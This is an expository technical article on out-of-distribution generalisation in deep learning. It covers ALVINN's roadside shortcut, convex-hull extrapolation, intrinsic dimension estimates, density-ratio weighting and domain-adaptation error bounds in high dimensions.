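# Out-of-distribution generalisation of deep learning in high-dimensional settings

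## What it means to generalise outside the training distribution

Deep learning fits large neural networks to examples. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the network's outputs match the examples, such as a photograph labelled "cat" or a view of the road paired with a slight left turn. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means performing well on inputs that come from a different source than those examples, or in different proportions. It is routinely necessary, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner or when a driving system trained on sunny roads is used in snow.

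An early, well-documented case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. The network steered test vehicles by mapping a camera image, reduced to 960 values, to one of 30 steering directions. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, describes training the network to match a person's steering during about four minutes of driving.

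One of Pomerleau's neural networks for steering a vehicle was trained on less than two miles of divided highway. Grass lined the left side of the road all along this stretch, appearing as a dark triangle in the corner of the image. The triangle grew as the vehicle drifted left, so its size was a good guide to how sharply to turn right. The trained network put large weights on the upper corners of the image and gave little weight to the centre and bottom. It then drove for about four miles until it reached a bridge with a concrete barrier in place of the grass, where the vehicle swerved and the safety driver took the wheel. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, Pomerleau found the cause only after extensive tests of the network's responses to different images. In one test of 180 highway images, the average steering error more than doubled on the 32 that contained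 a guardrail.

The training distribution, P, gives the probability of each combination of image and correct steering direction on the training road. The test distribution, Q, gives these probabilities for the roads where the vehicle drove itself. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Images of the bridge with its barrier were in the support of Q but not in that of P.

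The grass was a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label (the correct answer) in training but stops doing so after a shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the idea with a toy model that can be adapted to ALVINN. Suppose the only choice is left or right. The lane lines determine the correct choice on every road, while the grass agrees with it with a probability p that varies from road to road. If p is 0.99 in training, a network that relies only on the grass is right 99% of the time. On a road where p is 0.1, it is wrong 90% of the time. If p is the same on every training road, nothing in the data shows that the cue is unstable.

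### Why success on familiar data does not carry over

We should expect a model trained on data from P to perform well on fresh data from P. If a rule gives the wrong answer on more than 1 per cent of inputs from P, the chance that it gets 1,000 independent examples all right is less than 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A training procedure chooses among a great many rules, so a bad one might fit the examples by luck. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates a classic theorem that allows for this. Given enough examples for the flexibility of the class of rules, it is very likely that every rule in the class that fits them all will also have a low error on new inputs from P. This reasoning assumes that a mistake that is common in use would also have been common in training, which is no longer guaranteed when Q replaces P. If the training data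 contained no bridges, for example, a rule could be wrong about every bridge without making any errors in training.

Aaronson and colleagues give an example of a very small change in distribution. A network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, and is then used on photographs where that pixel is yellow. The rule "cat or dog" fits the training data perfectly, but so does "cat or dog, but swap the answers if the pixel is not red", and the two rules give opposite answers on every new photograph. Nobody expects a practical network to fail here, yet the classic theorem gives no reason why it should succeed. Something other than the training data has to favour one rule over the other.

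In symbols, Zhao writes the average error of a network f under Q as

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f),

where R_P(f) is the average error under P and Δ(f) is the price of changing distributions. Classical theory bounds the gap between the error on the training examples and R_P(f). Any bound on Δ(f) needs an assumption about how Q and P are related.

### Kinds of shift

Researchers sort such assumptions by what changes and what stays the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses three categories for robots, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same three for large general-purpose models. The driving cases below adapt examples from the robotics paper.

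| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which inputs occur | The correct label for each input | A network trained on daytime images drives at night |
| Label shift | How often each label occurs | What the inputs with a given label look like | A pedestrian detector moves to a country with more people on foot |
| Concept shift | The correct label for a given input | Nothing in particular | The steering wears, so the same command now turns the car less than the network predicts |

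ALVINN's bridge was a covariate shift. The correct way to steer across it was the same during and after training, but the training data contained no pictures of it. Real changes seldom involve only one kind of shift. A country with more pedestrians probably also has different clothes and pavements, so the images labelled "pedestrian" change as well as their frequency. Zhao says the most common mistake in this area is naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. Sinha and colleagues point out that OOD data has no agreed definition. In the broad sense, the term covers any Q that differs from P, even one that only has the same inputs in different proportions.

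### Rare inputs and absent inputs

Theory treats some distribution shifts very differently from others. Suppose bridges make up one frame in 1,000 during training and one in ten during use. The density ratio measures how many times likelier an input is in use (Q) than in training (P), so for bridge frames it is 100. Aaronson and colleagues show that the classic theorem still holds under this kind of shift, but requires more examples. If the density ratio never exceeds 100, a mistake that affects 1 per cent of inputs in use must affect at least 0.01 per cent of them in training, so exposing it takes roughly 100 times as many examples.

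If training contains no bridges at all, no number of examples is enough. Zhao proves this by comparing two worlds that are identical in everything the training data can contain but have opposite correct answers on bridges. The training data look the same in both, so the procedure cannot produce a different network for each, and any network it produces is wrong about bridges in at least one of them. The only way around this is to make an assumption that rules out one of the worlds, for instance that what stands beside a road has no bearing on how to steer along it.

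A network may fail to learn from a situation even when its training data includes it. Pomerleau considered training on a longer stretch of road that included some bridges, but doubted that it would help. Training lowers the total error over all frames. Relying on the grass improves steering on the vast majority of them, and the few frames with a bridge contribute too little to the total error to change what the network learns. The theorem does not cover this case, since it concerns rules that fit every example, and a small network may fit most examples well and a few badly. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can fail on rare inputs even when P and Q are identical, so some failures that look like the result of distribution shift are caused by scarce data.

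Knowledge from outside the data did help ALVINN. On three of every four presentations of a training image, Pomerleau altered a coherent patch of it, usually near the upper corners, to mimic a passing car or a missing strip of grass. The retrained network crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles without intervention. Adding random noise to each value separately had made the steering worse, because it blurred the thin lane lines but left the large patch of grass just as visible. Variety alone was therefore not enough. The patches worked because Pomerleau knew that roadsides change in blocks and that the correct steering does not change with them. The 21.2-mile run ended where the road changed width, which the patches did not imitate.

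### Three counts called dimension

Much of the worry about OOD generalisation concerns inputs of high dimension, and three different counts go by that name.

The ambient dimension, written d, is the number of input coordinates. For ALVINN it was 960. A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels has three values per pixel, so d is 6,220,800.

The intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe the data locally, and it is usually far smaller than d. For example, Pomerleau made 14 extra copies of each camera image for ALVINN, because a careful driver never shows a network how to recover from a mistake. Each copy was computed as if the vehicle were up to 0.6 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. A copy has 960 values, but the sideways shift and the angle determine all of them once the original image is given, so the possible copies of one image form a two-dimensional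 surface in a 960-dimensional space.

A factor of variation is a property of a scene that can change separately, such as the weather, the time of day or what stands beside the road. The number of factors is a different quantity from the number of values in a frame and from the intrinsic dimension. Nightfall changes one factor but alters nearly all of the six million values in a frame. A factor with only two settings, such as grass or a barrier beside the road, adds no continuous variable, so it does not change the intrinsic dimension. It does double the number of combinations a driver may meet, so ten such factors produce 1,024 combinations.

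High dimension is a problem because of the curse of dimensionality, which means that the space to be covered grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each of two axes into ten intervals makes a grid of 100 cells, and 100 well-placed examples put one in each. Ten axes divided the same way make 10^10 cells. A camera recording 30 frames a second would need more than ten years to collect one frame per cell, even if no two frames fell into the same one. ALVINN's 960 axes make 10^960 cells.

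Both the choice of dimension for the exponent and the assumption that every cell needs its own example are open to dispute. The calculation gives 100 for the surface of shifted and rotated images but 10^960 for the space around it. Every cell needs its own example only if the correct answer in one cell is no guide to the answer in the next.

### The claim and its opponents

The strong claim about OOD generalisation is that it is the central problem of deep learning, that it is unsolved, and that high dimension makes it worse. Each of these three claims could be true while the others are false.

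- **Dimension makes shift harder.** This is a matter for mathematics, and for experiments that vary one of the three counts while the rest of the task stays fixed.
- **The problem is unsolved.** The evidence here is how much performance the best current systems lose when the distribution changes and little else does.
- **The problem is central.** This is a comparison. It depends on how many of the failures that matter come from shift, as against scarce data, poor planning or anything else.

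Researchers often stress the importance of OOD generalisation. Aaronson and colleagues call it "a central problem in machine learning". Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) write in *Fail2Drive*, a set of simulated driving tests, that generalisation under shift "remains a central bottleneck" in closed-loop driving, where the system's own actions determine what it sees next. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental, although he was referring to how little data people need as well as how they cope with change. None of these researchers attributes the problem to the number of input coordinates in the remarks quoted here, so claims about the role of dimension need separate evidence.

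One opposing view is that sufficiently broad training data remove the shift. If the training set contains city and country, day and night, grass and barriers, then hardly anything the model meets in use is new, and only the proportions differ. *Contextures* (2025), a theory of how large pretrained models form their internal representations, takes roughly this view, holding that for such models "it suffices to study subpopulation shift", a change in the mix of groups. In support, Sinha and colleagues observed that larger models trained on larger and more varied datasets often brought the biggest improvements. But it is hard to know what the data cover. Zhao notes that the training mixture of a large model is usually opaque, so a model may look robust merely because the test resembles something in the training data. Sutskever also remarked in the interview with Patel that pretraining data are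 finite.

The other opposing view is that real data has structure that makes d unimportant. If the correct answer depends on only a few features, the remaining millions can change freely without harm, which is the idea behind the sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues. Smoothness may also help. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that learning can succeed well beyond small shifts for certain very smooth functions, though it too ranks OOD generalisation among the biggest challenges in machine learning for science. On this view, no real problem fills the grid of 10^960 cells. It is still disputed whether ordinary training finds the structure in the data. ALVINN's network, for example, steered by the grass even though its images contained the lane lines.

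## Why new inputs fall outside the training examples as dimension grows

A grid of 10^960 cells shows how thinly any dataset covers a high-dimensional space, but not where new inputs fall relative to the examples. Geometry offers one answer. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. On a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point x lies in the hull of the training examples x_1, ..., x_N exactly when it is a weighted average of them:

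x = λ_1 x_1 + ... + λ_N x_N, where no λ is negative and the λs add up to 1.

For photographs of equal size, the hull contains every picture that one could make by blending training photographs pixel by pixel. In the geometric sense of the words, a model interpolates when its input lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside. (Some researchers also use "interpolation" for fitting the training examples without error, which is a different thing.)

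Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training examples, so working models must be extrapolating all the time. Their argument challenges the first half of the common view that neural networks work because they interpolate and fail when they have to extrapolate.

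If 1,000 values of a single quantity are drawn at random, a new draw falls outside their range about once in 500 times. If each example instead consists of 1,000 independent quantities, a new point is within range on all of them only about 14% of the time. Falling inside the convex hull of the examples is even less likely, because the point must also be within range on every weighted sum of the quantities, such as the difference between two pixels.

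### How many examples it takes to surround a new point

Balestriero and colleagues consider points spread evenly through a ball. As d grows, a new point falls inside the hull only if the number of examples exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, a threshold they credit to the mathematicians Bárány and Füredi. For d = 100 this is about 1.1 × 10^13 points, more than eight million times the roughly 1.3 million training images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

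This figure is a correct minimum, but the number of points needed is far higher. Bárány and Füredi's theorem gives the sample size at which at least one of the N points is likely to fall inside the hull of the others. A sample of 10^13 points has 10^13 chances for that to happen, while a single new point has only one. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, calculated how much of the ball the hull fills. When d is large, (d/(2x))^(d/2) points fill a share e^(-x) of it. Filling half the ball corresponds to x ≈ 0.69, which requires about 10^93 points for d = 100.

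The number is so large because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball with 99% of the radius therefore has 0.99^1000, or about 4 × 10^-5, of the volume, so almost every random point in the full ball lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. In 100 dimensions, half the volume lies beyond 99.31% of the radius.

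If a new point lies at exactly that distance, 0.9931, from the centre, a hyperplane through it at right angles to the line from the centre cuts a cap off the ball. If no training example lies in the cap, the hull of the training examples is entirely on the other side of the hyperplane, so the new point is outside the hull. The cap fits into a ball of radius √(1 − 0.9931²) ≈ 0.117, so it holds at most 0.117^100, or about 10^-93, of the original ball's volume. It would take roughly 10^93 training examples before one landed in the cap.

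The number of examples needed depends heavily on the shape of the distribution, and real data does not fill a ball. Bonnet and colleagues cite an older result that the convex hull of random corners of a cube begins to fill the cube at about 1.213^d corners, which is only about 240 million for d = 100. Zhao, Tong and Huang (2024), in *On the Expected Number of Facets for the Convex Hull of Samples*, derived sample sizes large enough for a new point to fall inside the hull almost surely. These sizes grow exponentially with d when extreme values are common, and faster than exponentially for a normal distribution or a ball.

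### What happens with real images

Balestriero and colleagues tested three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. They reduced every image, either by cutting a patch from its centre or by blurring and shrinking it, and measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. This share fell exponentially as they kept more values per image, and became negligible well below full size. Their largest versions had 147 values, 19% of an MNIST image and less than 1% of an ImageNet image.

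A network makes its decision from internal features, so these may be a better place to look than pixels. The team therefore passed the images through ResNet-18, a common image network, already trained on ImageNet. It turns each image into 512 numbers, and the team picked 10, 20 or 30 of them at random.

| Test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
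| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Training the network brought more test images inside the hull on MNIST but not on ImageNet. On MNIST, with 20 features, 21% of test images were inside for a network with random weights and 52% for the trained one. On ImageNet, with 30 features, the share was 3% with random weights and 1% after training, compared with 22% for 30 random mixtures of the pixels.

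Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, used whole images and found that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the convex hull of its training set. The same was true of CIFAR-10 in the 64 features that a trained network computes just before its decision. The test images were still relatively close to the hull. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from it, while pairs of training images were 4,838 units apart on average and 13,621 at most. Random points would have been much farther from the hull.

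### Curved data in a flat space

According to the manifold hypothesis, high-dimensional data such as images lies on or near a curved surface (a manifold) of much lower dimension. The hypothesis is supported by the fact that small changes in brightness or contrast turn one natural image into another, while randomly chosen pixels almost never make a meaningful picture. Many researchers would therefore object that images do not really have thousands of dimensions. If the intrinsic dimension is low, one might expect new images to fall inside the hull of the training examples.

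New inputs can fall outside the convex hull of the training examples even when the data has low intrinsic dimension. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because one number, the angle, fixes a position on it. The convex hull of any finite set of points on the circle is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, which are the training examples. Every new point on the circle is therefore outside the hull, even after a billion examples.

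Balestriero and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. They sampled points from a one-dimensional path that bends through more and more dimensions, and the number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially. The number did not change when they placed data in a flat four-dimensional space and added coordinates around it. Hull membership depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds the data, and the intrinsic dimension and the ambient dimension d have no effect of their own.

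Images behave like points on the circle. The shifted copies that Pomerleau made of ALVINN's camera images vary smoothly with the vehicle's position, but averaging a view from the left and a view from the right gives a double exposure with two faint sets of lane lines, not the view from the middle. The real view from the middle will usually lie outside the hull of the other two, even though it shows the road from a position between theirs.

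Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tried to remove the curvature in the data before checking whether test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images. For networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the study compressed the 128 activities of the last hidden layer into a few numbers, using a second network that learned to reconstruct the activities from those numbers. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy, and in those coordinates nearly all test images fell inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half did.

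This result is consistent with the earlier ones, because whether a point is inside the hull depends on the coordinates. Balestriero and colleagues had warned about compression for this reason. They used eight popular methods to compress the corners of a cube in 8 or more dimensions down to two. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but many appeared to be surrounded in the resulting pictures. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression is easier to defend, since it kept the information the network needed for its decisions. But if the same image is inside the hull in one set of coordinates and outside it in another, hull membership is unlikely to be a basic fact about what a model can handle.

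### Distance to the nearest example

Intrinsic dimension does affect the distance from a new input to the nearest training example. On the circle, increasing the number of evenly spaced examples from 10 to 1,000 makes that distance about 100 times smaller, although new points still fall outside the convex hull.

If data has intrinsic dimension k, the number of examples within a small distance r of a point grows as r^k. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) explains that the usual estimators of intrinsic dimension rely on this assumption. With N examples, the nearest one lies at the distance where the expected count reaches about one, so the distance shrinks in proportion to N^(-1/k), regardless of the ambient dimension. Halving it takes about 2^k times as much data, which is 4 times as much for a two-dimensional surface such as ALVINN's shifted and rotated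 views, and 1,024 times as much for k = 10.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tested whether learning follows the same pattern. They used an image generator whose pictures depend on 128 input numbers, and froze some of these to control the intrinsic dimension. They then trained a network to tell basenjis from beagles, two dog breeds. When they kept the image size fixed and raised the number of free inputs from 16 to 32, 64 and 128, the network needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. When they left all 128 inputs free and varied the image width from 16 to 256 pixels, the number of examples needed changed little or not at all.

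This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that d makes learning hard, but it has two limits. The team resized images by repeating or dropping pixels, and repeated pixels add coordinates but nothing new to learn. The test images also came from the same generator with the same settings as the training images, so the experiment tests learning from limited data without a distribution shift.

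### How many dimensions images have

Pope and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of real datasets. Their estimator looks at the m nearest neighbours of a point. Writing T_j for the distance to the j-th nearest, the estimate is

k ≈ [ (1/(m − 1)) × Σ log(T_m / T_j) ]^(-1), with j running from 1 to m − 1.

In high dimensions most neighbours are almost equally far away, so the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are small, and the estimate is large. Depending on m, the team obtained 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values each.

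These figures are still large as exponents, although they are far smaller than 150,528 and are often cited as good news. Halving the distance to the nearest example takes 67 million times as many images at k = 26 and about 9 trillion times as many at k = 43. At k = 40, collecting ten times as much data reduces the distance by only about 6%.

Later work suggests that the true values are higher. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. They added a little noise to an image many times and recorded the direction in which the model would move each noisy copy to clean it. Close to the data surface, these directions point straight back at it, so together they show how many directions lead off the surface. The number of remaining directions is the intrinsic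 dimension. On artificial images with a true dimension of 100, this method returned 98 and 100, whereas the nearest-neighbour method returned between 34 and 40. On MNIST it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, while the nearest-neighbour method gave 13 or 14 for the whole dataset. As a check, the team trained networks to compress each digit to a short list of numbers and rebuild it. The rebuilding error was still falling steeply when the list had 14 numbers, and it levelled off near the new estimates.

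Estimates of intrinsic dimension can vary widely between methods. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on the same images of the digit 1 and got estimates from about 8 to 85. It also ran them on pictures of a sculpted face that varied only in camera position (two numbers) and lighting (one), so the correct answer was 3, but the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7.

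Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, showed that the nearest-neighbour methods underestimate intrinsic dimension by more as the true dimension rises. They also proved that a layer cannot raise the intrinsic dimension if it stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor, which is true of almost every kind of network layer. Yet the estimates regularly rise over the early layers, so the estimators cannot be trusted inside networks, even for comparing one layer with the next. This criticism does not apply to the dog-breed experiment, because Pope and colleagues set the number of free inputs themselves.

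A dataset may also have no single intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that image datasets lie on several separate surfaces, roughly one for each class, with different dimensions. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) likewise found large differences between classes. It also found that, for some datasets, shrinking the images reduced the ambient dimension faster than the intrinsic dimension, which gives limited support to the idea that the two do not rise together.

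### Correct answers outside the hull

Most test points in high dimensions lie outside the hull of the training examples, "effectively turning generalization into an extrapolation problem", as *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) puts it. This argument remains popular, but it does not explain why models fail under a shift in distribution. Every CIFAR-10 test image in Yousefzadeh's study was outside the hull, and by 2021 the best networks classified 99.37% of those images correctly, according to figures that Pope and colleagues collected. Being outside the hull therefore cannot be what causes the errors, because the correctly classified images were outside it too. In an example from Aaronson and colleagues, photographs with a yellow corner pixel are also outside the hull of training photographs whose corner is always red, and nobody expects them to cause trouble.

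Balestriero and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and called for better definitions of interpolation and extrapolation. Yousefzadeh distinguished moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as using a shoe classifier to find tumours in a liver scan. Only the second kind corresponds to a shift in distribution, and checking whether an input lies outside the hull does not distinguish between the two.

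*Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (Zeni, Anelli and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces within it. Once the description of each atom's surroundings had 10 to 20 numbers, almost no test case was inside the hull. For several metals and semiconductors, the only exceptions were exact duplicates of training cases. Yet the models reached their best accuracy only with these longer descriptions. The density of training examples around a test case gave information about the error, whereas whether the case was inside the hull did not.

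Bonnasse-Gahot found the same in image networks. When each image was described by 16 numbers, half the test images fell inside the hull, and the distance to the nearest training example predicted which images a network would classify correctly. Knowing whether an image was inside the hull added little reliable information. An image inside the hull could still be far from every training example, which made it more likely to be misclassified.

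Distance is a better guide than the hull, but it also depends on how the inputs are represented. Yousefzadeh notes that changing the background behind a cat moves the image a long way in pixel space without changing the correct answer. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) therefore treats two inputs as similar if small changes to the network's weights affect its output for both in the same way. Accuracy was higher where test inputs resembled the training data by this measure. Digits left out of training did not form clear groups of their own, even 7, which looks much like the 1 that was in the training data.

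The rule that more data brings the nearest example closer also requires the new input to come from P. More training images of roads with grass verges would have left ALVINN's bridge about as far from the nearest training image as before. When the intrinsic dimension is low, fewer examples are needed to cover the surface on which the training data lies, but this does not help with inputs that lie elsewhere.

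## Why small shifts in many inputs add up to a large one

Two distributions can be almost identical in every coordinate and still hardly overlap as a whole. If the coordinates are independent, the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its coordinates, so tiny differences compound across all d coordinates.

### A range 1 per cent wider

Suppose that an input has d independent coordinates, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in training and between 0 and 1.01 at test time. About 99% of the test values of any single coordinate still lie in the training range. But a test point is in the support of the training distribution P only if all its coordinates are in that range, which has probability (1/1.01)^d. At d = 1,000, this is about 5 in 100,000.

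At d = 1,000, the average test point has about ten coordinates out of range, each by at most 0.01. More training data would not help, because these points lie outside the support of the training distribution, not just outside the convex hull of a finite sample.

### A tenth of a standard deviation

Overlap can also fail when the supports are identical. Let every coordinate follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 in training and mean 0.1 in use. Both distributions can produce any input at all. The density ratio at an input x is

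w(x) = exp(0.1 (x_1 + ... + x_d) − 0.005 d).

The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which counts each training example in proportion to its density ratio. If night scenes are five times likelier in use than in training, an error on a night scene counts five times. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, give the identity behind it:

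R_Q(f) = the average over P of w(x) × (the error of f at x).

The identity is exact for an average over infinitely many examples, but in a finite sample a few examples with large weights can dominate. If the individual errors all have the same variance, a weighted average of n errors is as noisy as a plain average of n/m errors, where m is the mean of w². (The mean of w itself is always 1.) For one coordinate of the Gaussian example, m is e^0.01, or about 1.01. For 1,000 coordinates it is e^10, or about 22,000. A weighted average over a training set the size of ImageNet, with 1.3 million images, would then be as noisy as a plain average over about 59 images.

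In this case, half of the training examples have a weight below 0.007, and fewer than one in 1,000 together account for half of the total weight.

| Coordinates (d) | Wider range: test points in the training support | Shifted Gaussians: mean squared density ratio | Shifted Gaussians: best accuracy at telling P from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 | 52% |
| 10 | 91% | 1.1 | 56% |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 69% |
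| 1,000 | 0.005% | 22,000 | 94% |

In practice, the ratio w(x) is also unknown and must be estimated from data. Lee and Ma note that importance weighting is highly sensitive to errors in this estimate, and Zhao calls estimating the ratio in high dimensions an OOD problem in its own right.

A "doubly robust" method reduces this sensitivity. It fits a pilot model, applies it to unlabelled test inputs, and uses the reweighted training data only to correct the pilot's mistakes. Lee and Ma proved the first finite-sample error bound for this method. The bound includes the product of the density ratio error and the pilot error, so two errors of 0.1 contribute in proportion to 0.01.

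This helps when the estimate of the ratio is poor, but not when the ratio is large, because another term in the bound grows with the highest ratio that the estimate allows. A typical test point in the Gaussian example has a ratio of about 150. If that is the highest ratio allowed, it takes about 27 million labelled examples to bring the term below 1 at 95% confidence.

### What a ceiling on the density ratio demands

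The theorem that Aaronson and colleagues restated still holds after a change of distribution as long as the density ratio stays below some ceiling, such as 100. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) showed in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that this condition is very restrictive in high dimensions.

Their subject was medical and social studies that compare treated with untreated people. Researchers like to record many characteristics of each person, because this makes it less likely that they have missed a relevant one. But the more they record, the easier it becomes to predict who received the treatment, and the less the two groups overlap. The mathematics is the same with P and Q in place of the two groups. If the density ratio always lies between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling, then

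average difference in means per coordinate ≤ √(v B / d),

where v is the largest variance of the inputs along any direction and B depends only on the floor and the ceiling. For ratios between 1/100 and 100, B is 98. If the coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1, the means can differ by at most 0.31 on average at d = 1,000. For a colour frame with 6,220,800 values, the limit is 0.004.

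A related result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an input gives, on average, about which distribution it came from. Each coordinate adds its own contribution to the total, and none can be negative. With ratios between 1/100 and 100 the total cannot exceed about 4.5, whatever d is. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation contributes 0.005 per coordinate, which would use up the whole allowance after about 900 coordinates. (Gaussians are an extreme case. D'Amour and colleagues point out that any shift between two of them breaks every ceiling, even in one dimension, because the ratio grows without limit in the tails.)

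One could make no predictions for inputs where overlap is poor. Researchers who compare treatments do this and call it trimming. Suppose P and Q supply equal numbers of inputs in the Gaussian example, and one keeps only those whose odds of coming from Q lie between 1:9 and 9:1. About 18% of the inputs remain at d = 1,000, and fewer than one in a million remain at d = 10,000.

Small shifts add up this way only if the coordinates carry separate information. If 1,000 pixels always show the same brightness, shifting them all by a tenth of a standard deviation changes only one number, and the mean squared density ratio is 1.01 instead of 22,000. In the formula, v then grows in proportion to d, so the limit no longer tightens as d increases. D'Amour and colleagues show that the same happens when a few hidden factors account for most of the variation. P and Q also still overlap if they differ in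 only a few coordinates and overlap in those.

Neighbouring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, so using the full d in the exponent exaggerates the effect of many natural changes. But correlation can also increase the effect of a change. If two neighbouring pixels were nearly equal throughout training, a small difference between them is a large departure from P, and a new camera with slightly more noise produces such differences all over the image.

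### Bounds that add a distance to the training error

The classic guarantees for learning under shift say that the test error is at most the training error plus a distance between P and Q. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, begin with the simplest version:

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + D_1(P, Q) + (the difference between the two labelling rules).

D_1 is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. With the wider range and d = 1,000, the set of points with at least one coordinate above 1 has probability zero under P and 0.99995 under Q, so D_1 is almost 2. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for d = 70 and above.

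Ben-David and colleagues regarded D_1 as needlessly strict, because it takes in sets that have nothing to do with the classifiers under consideration. They replaced it with a distance, D_H, that counts only sets on which two classifiers from the chosen class disagree:

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ D_H(P, Q) + λ,

where λ is the lowest total of training error and test error that any single classifier in the class achieves. The proof compares f with that best classifier, g. If f is wrong about a test input, then either g is wrong too or f and g disagree. They disagree more often under Q than under P by at most ½ D_H, by the definition of the distance. And under P they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these pieces together gives the bound.

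D_H is useful partly because it requires no labels from Q. A closely related distance comes from training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, with higher accuracy meaning a larger distance. This distance depends on which class of classifiers is used. For example, with the wider range and d = 1,000, checking every coordinate for a value above 1 separates P from Q almost perfectly, while a linear rule that compares the sum of the coordinates with a threshold is right only 61% of the time.

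Restricting the class only delays the problem. For linear classifiers and the wider range, the distance term exceeds 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss, by the time there are about 6,000 coordinates. For the shifted Gaussians, it does so by the time there are about 180, and it is at least 0.89 at d = 1,000. Estimating the distance from samples adds a margin that grows with the flexibility of the class. For linear classifiers with 1,000 inputs, that margin stays above 1 until there are about 440,000 unlabelled examples from each distribution.

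When the bound is empty, the distance between P and Q is too crude a summary to rule out failure, but the model won't necessarily fail.

### Whether a cleverer method could avoid these terms

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that the distance and λ reflect a real obstacle and not only a weak proof. Any algorithm given labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q needs both terms to be small.

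One of their examples places inputs at evenly spaced points on a line. The training inputs are every other point, all labelled 0, and the test inputs are the points in between, all labelled 1. No input changes its label, so this is a pure covariate shift. Moving the points closer together makes the distance between P and Q arbitrarily small, at least for classifiers that split the line at a threshold. Such a classifier can fit either set perfectly, but one that fits the training set perfectly is wrong about nearly every test input, because λ is close to 1.

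A small λ is not enough either if the distance is large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that a large λ or a large distance can each push the error above one half, with probability above one half. Reweighting does not reliably solve this. The impossibility paper describes pairs of tasks that look the same in the training data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and makes it much worse in the other.

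These are worst cases, and the alternating labels are contrived. Still, they show that the covariate shift assumption, which most reweighting methods rely on, guarantees very little by itself.

### A tighter distance

Recent work has tried to make the bounds usable when the supports differ. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found that the term comparing the two labelling rules can take any value in this case. The term averages the difference between the rules over inputs that only one of the distributions can produce, and the data from the other distribution define no rule for those inputs.

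Their solution uses optimal transport, which finds how to rearrange the probability in P to match Q while moving it the least total distance. This pairs each test input with nearby training inputs, so there are always labels to compare. Apart from a smoothing term, the resulting bound includes two penalties. The first is the average distance between paired inputs, multiplied by how fast the model's error can change as its input changes. The second is the difference between paired labels.

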